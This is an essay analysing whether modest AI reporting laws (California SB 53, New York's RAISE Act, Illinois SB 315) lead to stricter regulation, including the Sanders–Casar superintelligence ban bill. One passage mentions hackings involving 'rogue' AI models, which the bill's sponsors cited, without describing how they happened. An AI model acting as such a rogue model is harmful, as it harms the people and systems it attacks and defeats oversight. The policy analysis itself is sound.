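Anthropic fits the prediction that supporters of reporting laws would go on to want stricter rules. The company supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all require AI developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time "to go beyond transparency". He wanted the government to be able to block models that failed safety tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can keep unsafe aircraft from flying. He added that even stricter rules might become necessary.

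Amodei had seen disclosure as a way to gather evidence for better-targeted laws later, so he intended A to help with B. But his main reason for wanting B in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws, which Anthropic would have known about without any state law. More capable AI was therefore probably the main cause of his support for B. His proposal limits the government to four kinds of risk and calls for protection against political favouritism, which would make it harder for a teachers' union to use the regulator as Ball feared.

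### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

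State reporting laws did not obviously lead to Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026), which quotes The Hill, the sponsors cited a series of hackings involving "rogue" models. Those incidents could have prompted the bill even if no state had regulated AI.

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that Sanders' bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. It would outlaw any system with a listed trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so the bill would apparently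 ban models already in use. Schauer would call this excess breadth, since the complaint is about the bill itself.

The bill also relies on slippery-slope reasoning. Its sponsors want to ban a present ability (A) because they fear what it could lead to (B). The mechanism is plausible, since AI that speeds up AI research can help produce more capable AI. But the sponsors need to show that banning every system with that ability is worth the loss, just as their opponents need to show that a reporting law is likely to lead to licensing.

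In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" to ban AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might win Republican support. Under the ad hominem heuristic, opponents of the larger bill should be wary, especially since Casar pointed to the larger bill when an interviewer asked how the ban would work. A Republican who liked the narrow ban could judge the slippery-slope risk by asking whether existing agencies could enforce it. If the ban needed a new department, passing it would make the rest of the larger bill easier to carry out.

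### Three state laws

The state laws are a better test of slippage, because legislators actually passed them one after another.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
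| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to employees who report concerns |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes how the three states' laws differ on audits and whistleblower rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that Illinois modelled its law in significant part on California's and New York's, which is better evidence of influence than the order in which the laws passed. The firm also advises developers to start from the documents they prepared for those two states. The earlier laws may therefore have lowered the cost of complying with Illinois's and given companies less reason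 to fight it. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill, SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), though three technology trade groups opposed it. But both companies had published safety frameworks before any state required them.

The audits are the clearest step beyond the earlier laws, and Illinois can't have copied them from the laws California and New York enacted. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026, and New York's bill required them until negotiators removed them after months of industry pressure, so supporters wanted audits before any of the three laws existed. Wiener also says he worked with New York legislators, which suggests a shared agenda. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports another common cause, the federal government's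 "lack of leadership", which Governor JB Pritzker criticised when he signed the law.

The Illinois bill passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to the website anintent, which cites NBC News. The majorities were so large that the earlier laws probably didn't decide the outcome, although they may have helped make the bill uncontroversial. They seem to have influenced Illinois's reporting rules more than its decision to require audits.

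The audits check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its models are safe. The NYU center wants other states to set standards for the frameworks themselves, and hopes that differing state laws will eventually push Congress to act. If a state sets such standards and relies on what auditors found in Illinois, the audits will have helped cause the next step.

Illinois's law contains some barriers to further steps. It stops cities from adding their own rules for frontier models, and private citizens can't sue under it. But from 2027, large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed ownership details and paid a fee. This registration resembles licensing, but it doesn't involve judging whether the model is safe. From 2029, the agency that receives incident reports must also recommend updates to the law every year. If Ball is right, the agency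 will tend to ask for wider powers even in years with few incidents.

### Steps in the other direction

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Wiener called the bill a liability law, said "that didn't fly", and replaced it with a transparency law, SB 53. The new bill began with the least controversial parts of the old one, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. It gained its reporting rules after a group Newsom had appointed issued recommendations.

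New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53 in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, negotiators dropped this ban and cut the fines to a tenth of their original size. Hochul presented the result as building on California's framework, so SB 53 seems to have made New York's law milder by giving negotiators a weaker template.

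Congress could preempt state AI laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed this in 2024 for rules aimed at AI models. In July 2025, the Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but New York and Illinois still enacted theirs. Preemption would keep one state's law from leading to another's, but a federal law that set national rules in their place could itself become a first step toward further regulation. Illinois offers a more limited alternative by letting companies follow equivalent federal rules, provided those rules also require audits.

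### Whether refusal brings harsher rules

A reader of Ball's essay shared his fears but thought "minimal regulation" might still be necessary. Without an AI agency to turn to after a scandal, the reader argued, politicians would panic and pass broader rules that would be subject to the same political pressures.

An invented example shows when this reply works. Suppose a disaster would lead to harsh rules 60% of the time without a modest law and 40% of the time with one. If no disaster happens, the modest law raises the chance of harsh rules from 2% to 5%. With a 20% chance of disaster, the modest law lowers the overall chance of harsh rules from 13.6% to 12%. With a 5% chance of disaster, the law raises the overall chance from 4.9% to about 6.8%. On these figures, someone who fears harsh rules should support the modest law only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. People who think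 AI is fairly safe therefore have less reason to accept the reply.

California's experience doesn't settle the matter. The veto of SB 1047 led to a milder law, but no AI disaster occurred in between to cause a panic. The hackings of 2026 did lead to a much harsher bill in Congress, even though three states had already passed modest laws. Those laws evidently didn't satisfy Sanders and Casar, but they may have satisfied other people who would otherwise have joined them.

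Aaronson objected that the stalking-horse argument would count against any AI regulation. Ball's argument is more selective. He told a reader of Hyperdimensional that he would prefer narrow enforcement by the attorney general to an agency whose staff "do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models all day". Another reader replied that technology companies have political influence too. They could use it to weaken an agency, as industry pressure helped weaken New York's bill.

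### Did fear of later steps defeat SB 1047?

SB 1047 is the best candidate for a rule that most legislators accepted but that failed because of fears about what it might lead to. Those fears didn't stop most legislators from voting for the bill, which passed the Senate 32 to 1 and then the Assembly 48 to 16. Overriding the governor's veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and legislators didn't try.

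Newsom's stated objections were to the bill itself. He wrote that it judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes Ball's view that Newsom still meant California to be "America's main AI regulator if need be". If Ball is right, Newsom probably did not fear further regulation.

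Neither Newsom's veto message nor the votes show that SB 1047 failed because of a slippery-slope argument, though investors who saw the bill as a pretext for stricter regulation may have influenced him, and he might not have admitted it. The trade groups that fought Illinois's audits also objected to the audits themselves, arguing that there were no certified auditors or agreed standards yet. Researchers could test whether slippery-slope arguments affect legislators by asking those who oppose a reporting bill whether they would support it if a constitutional rule prohibited licensing.
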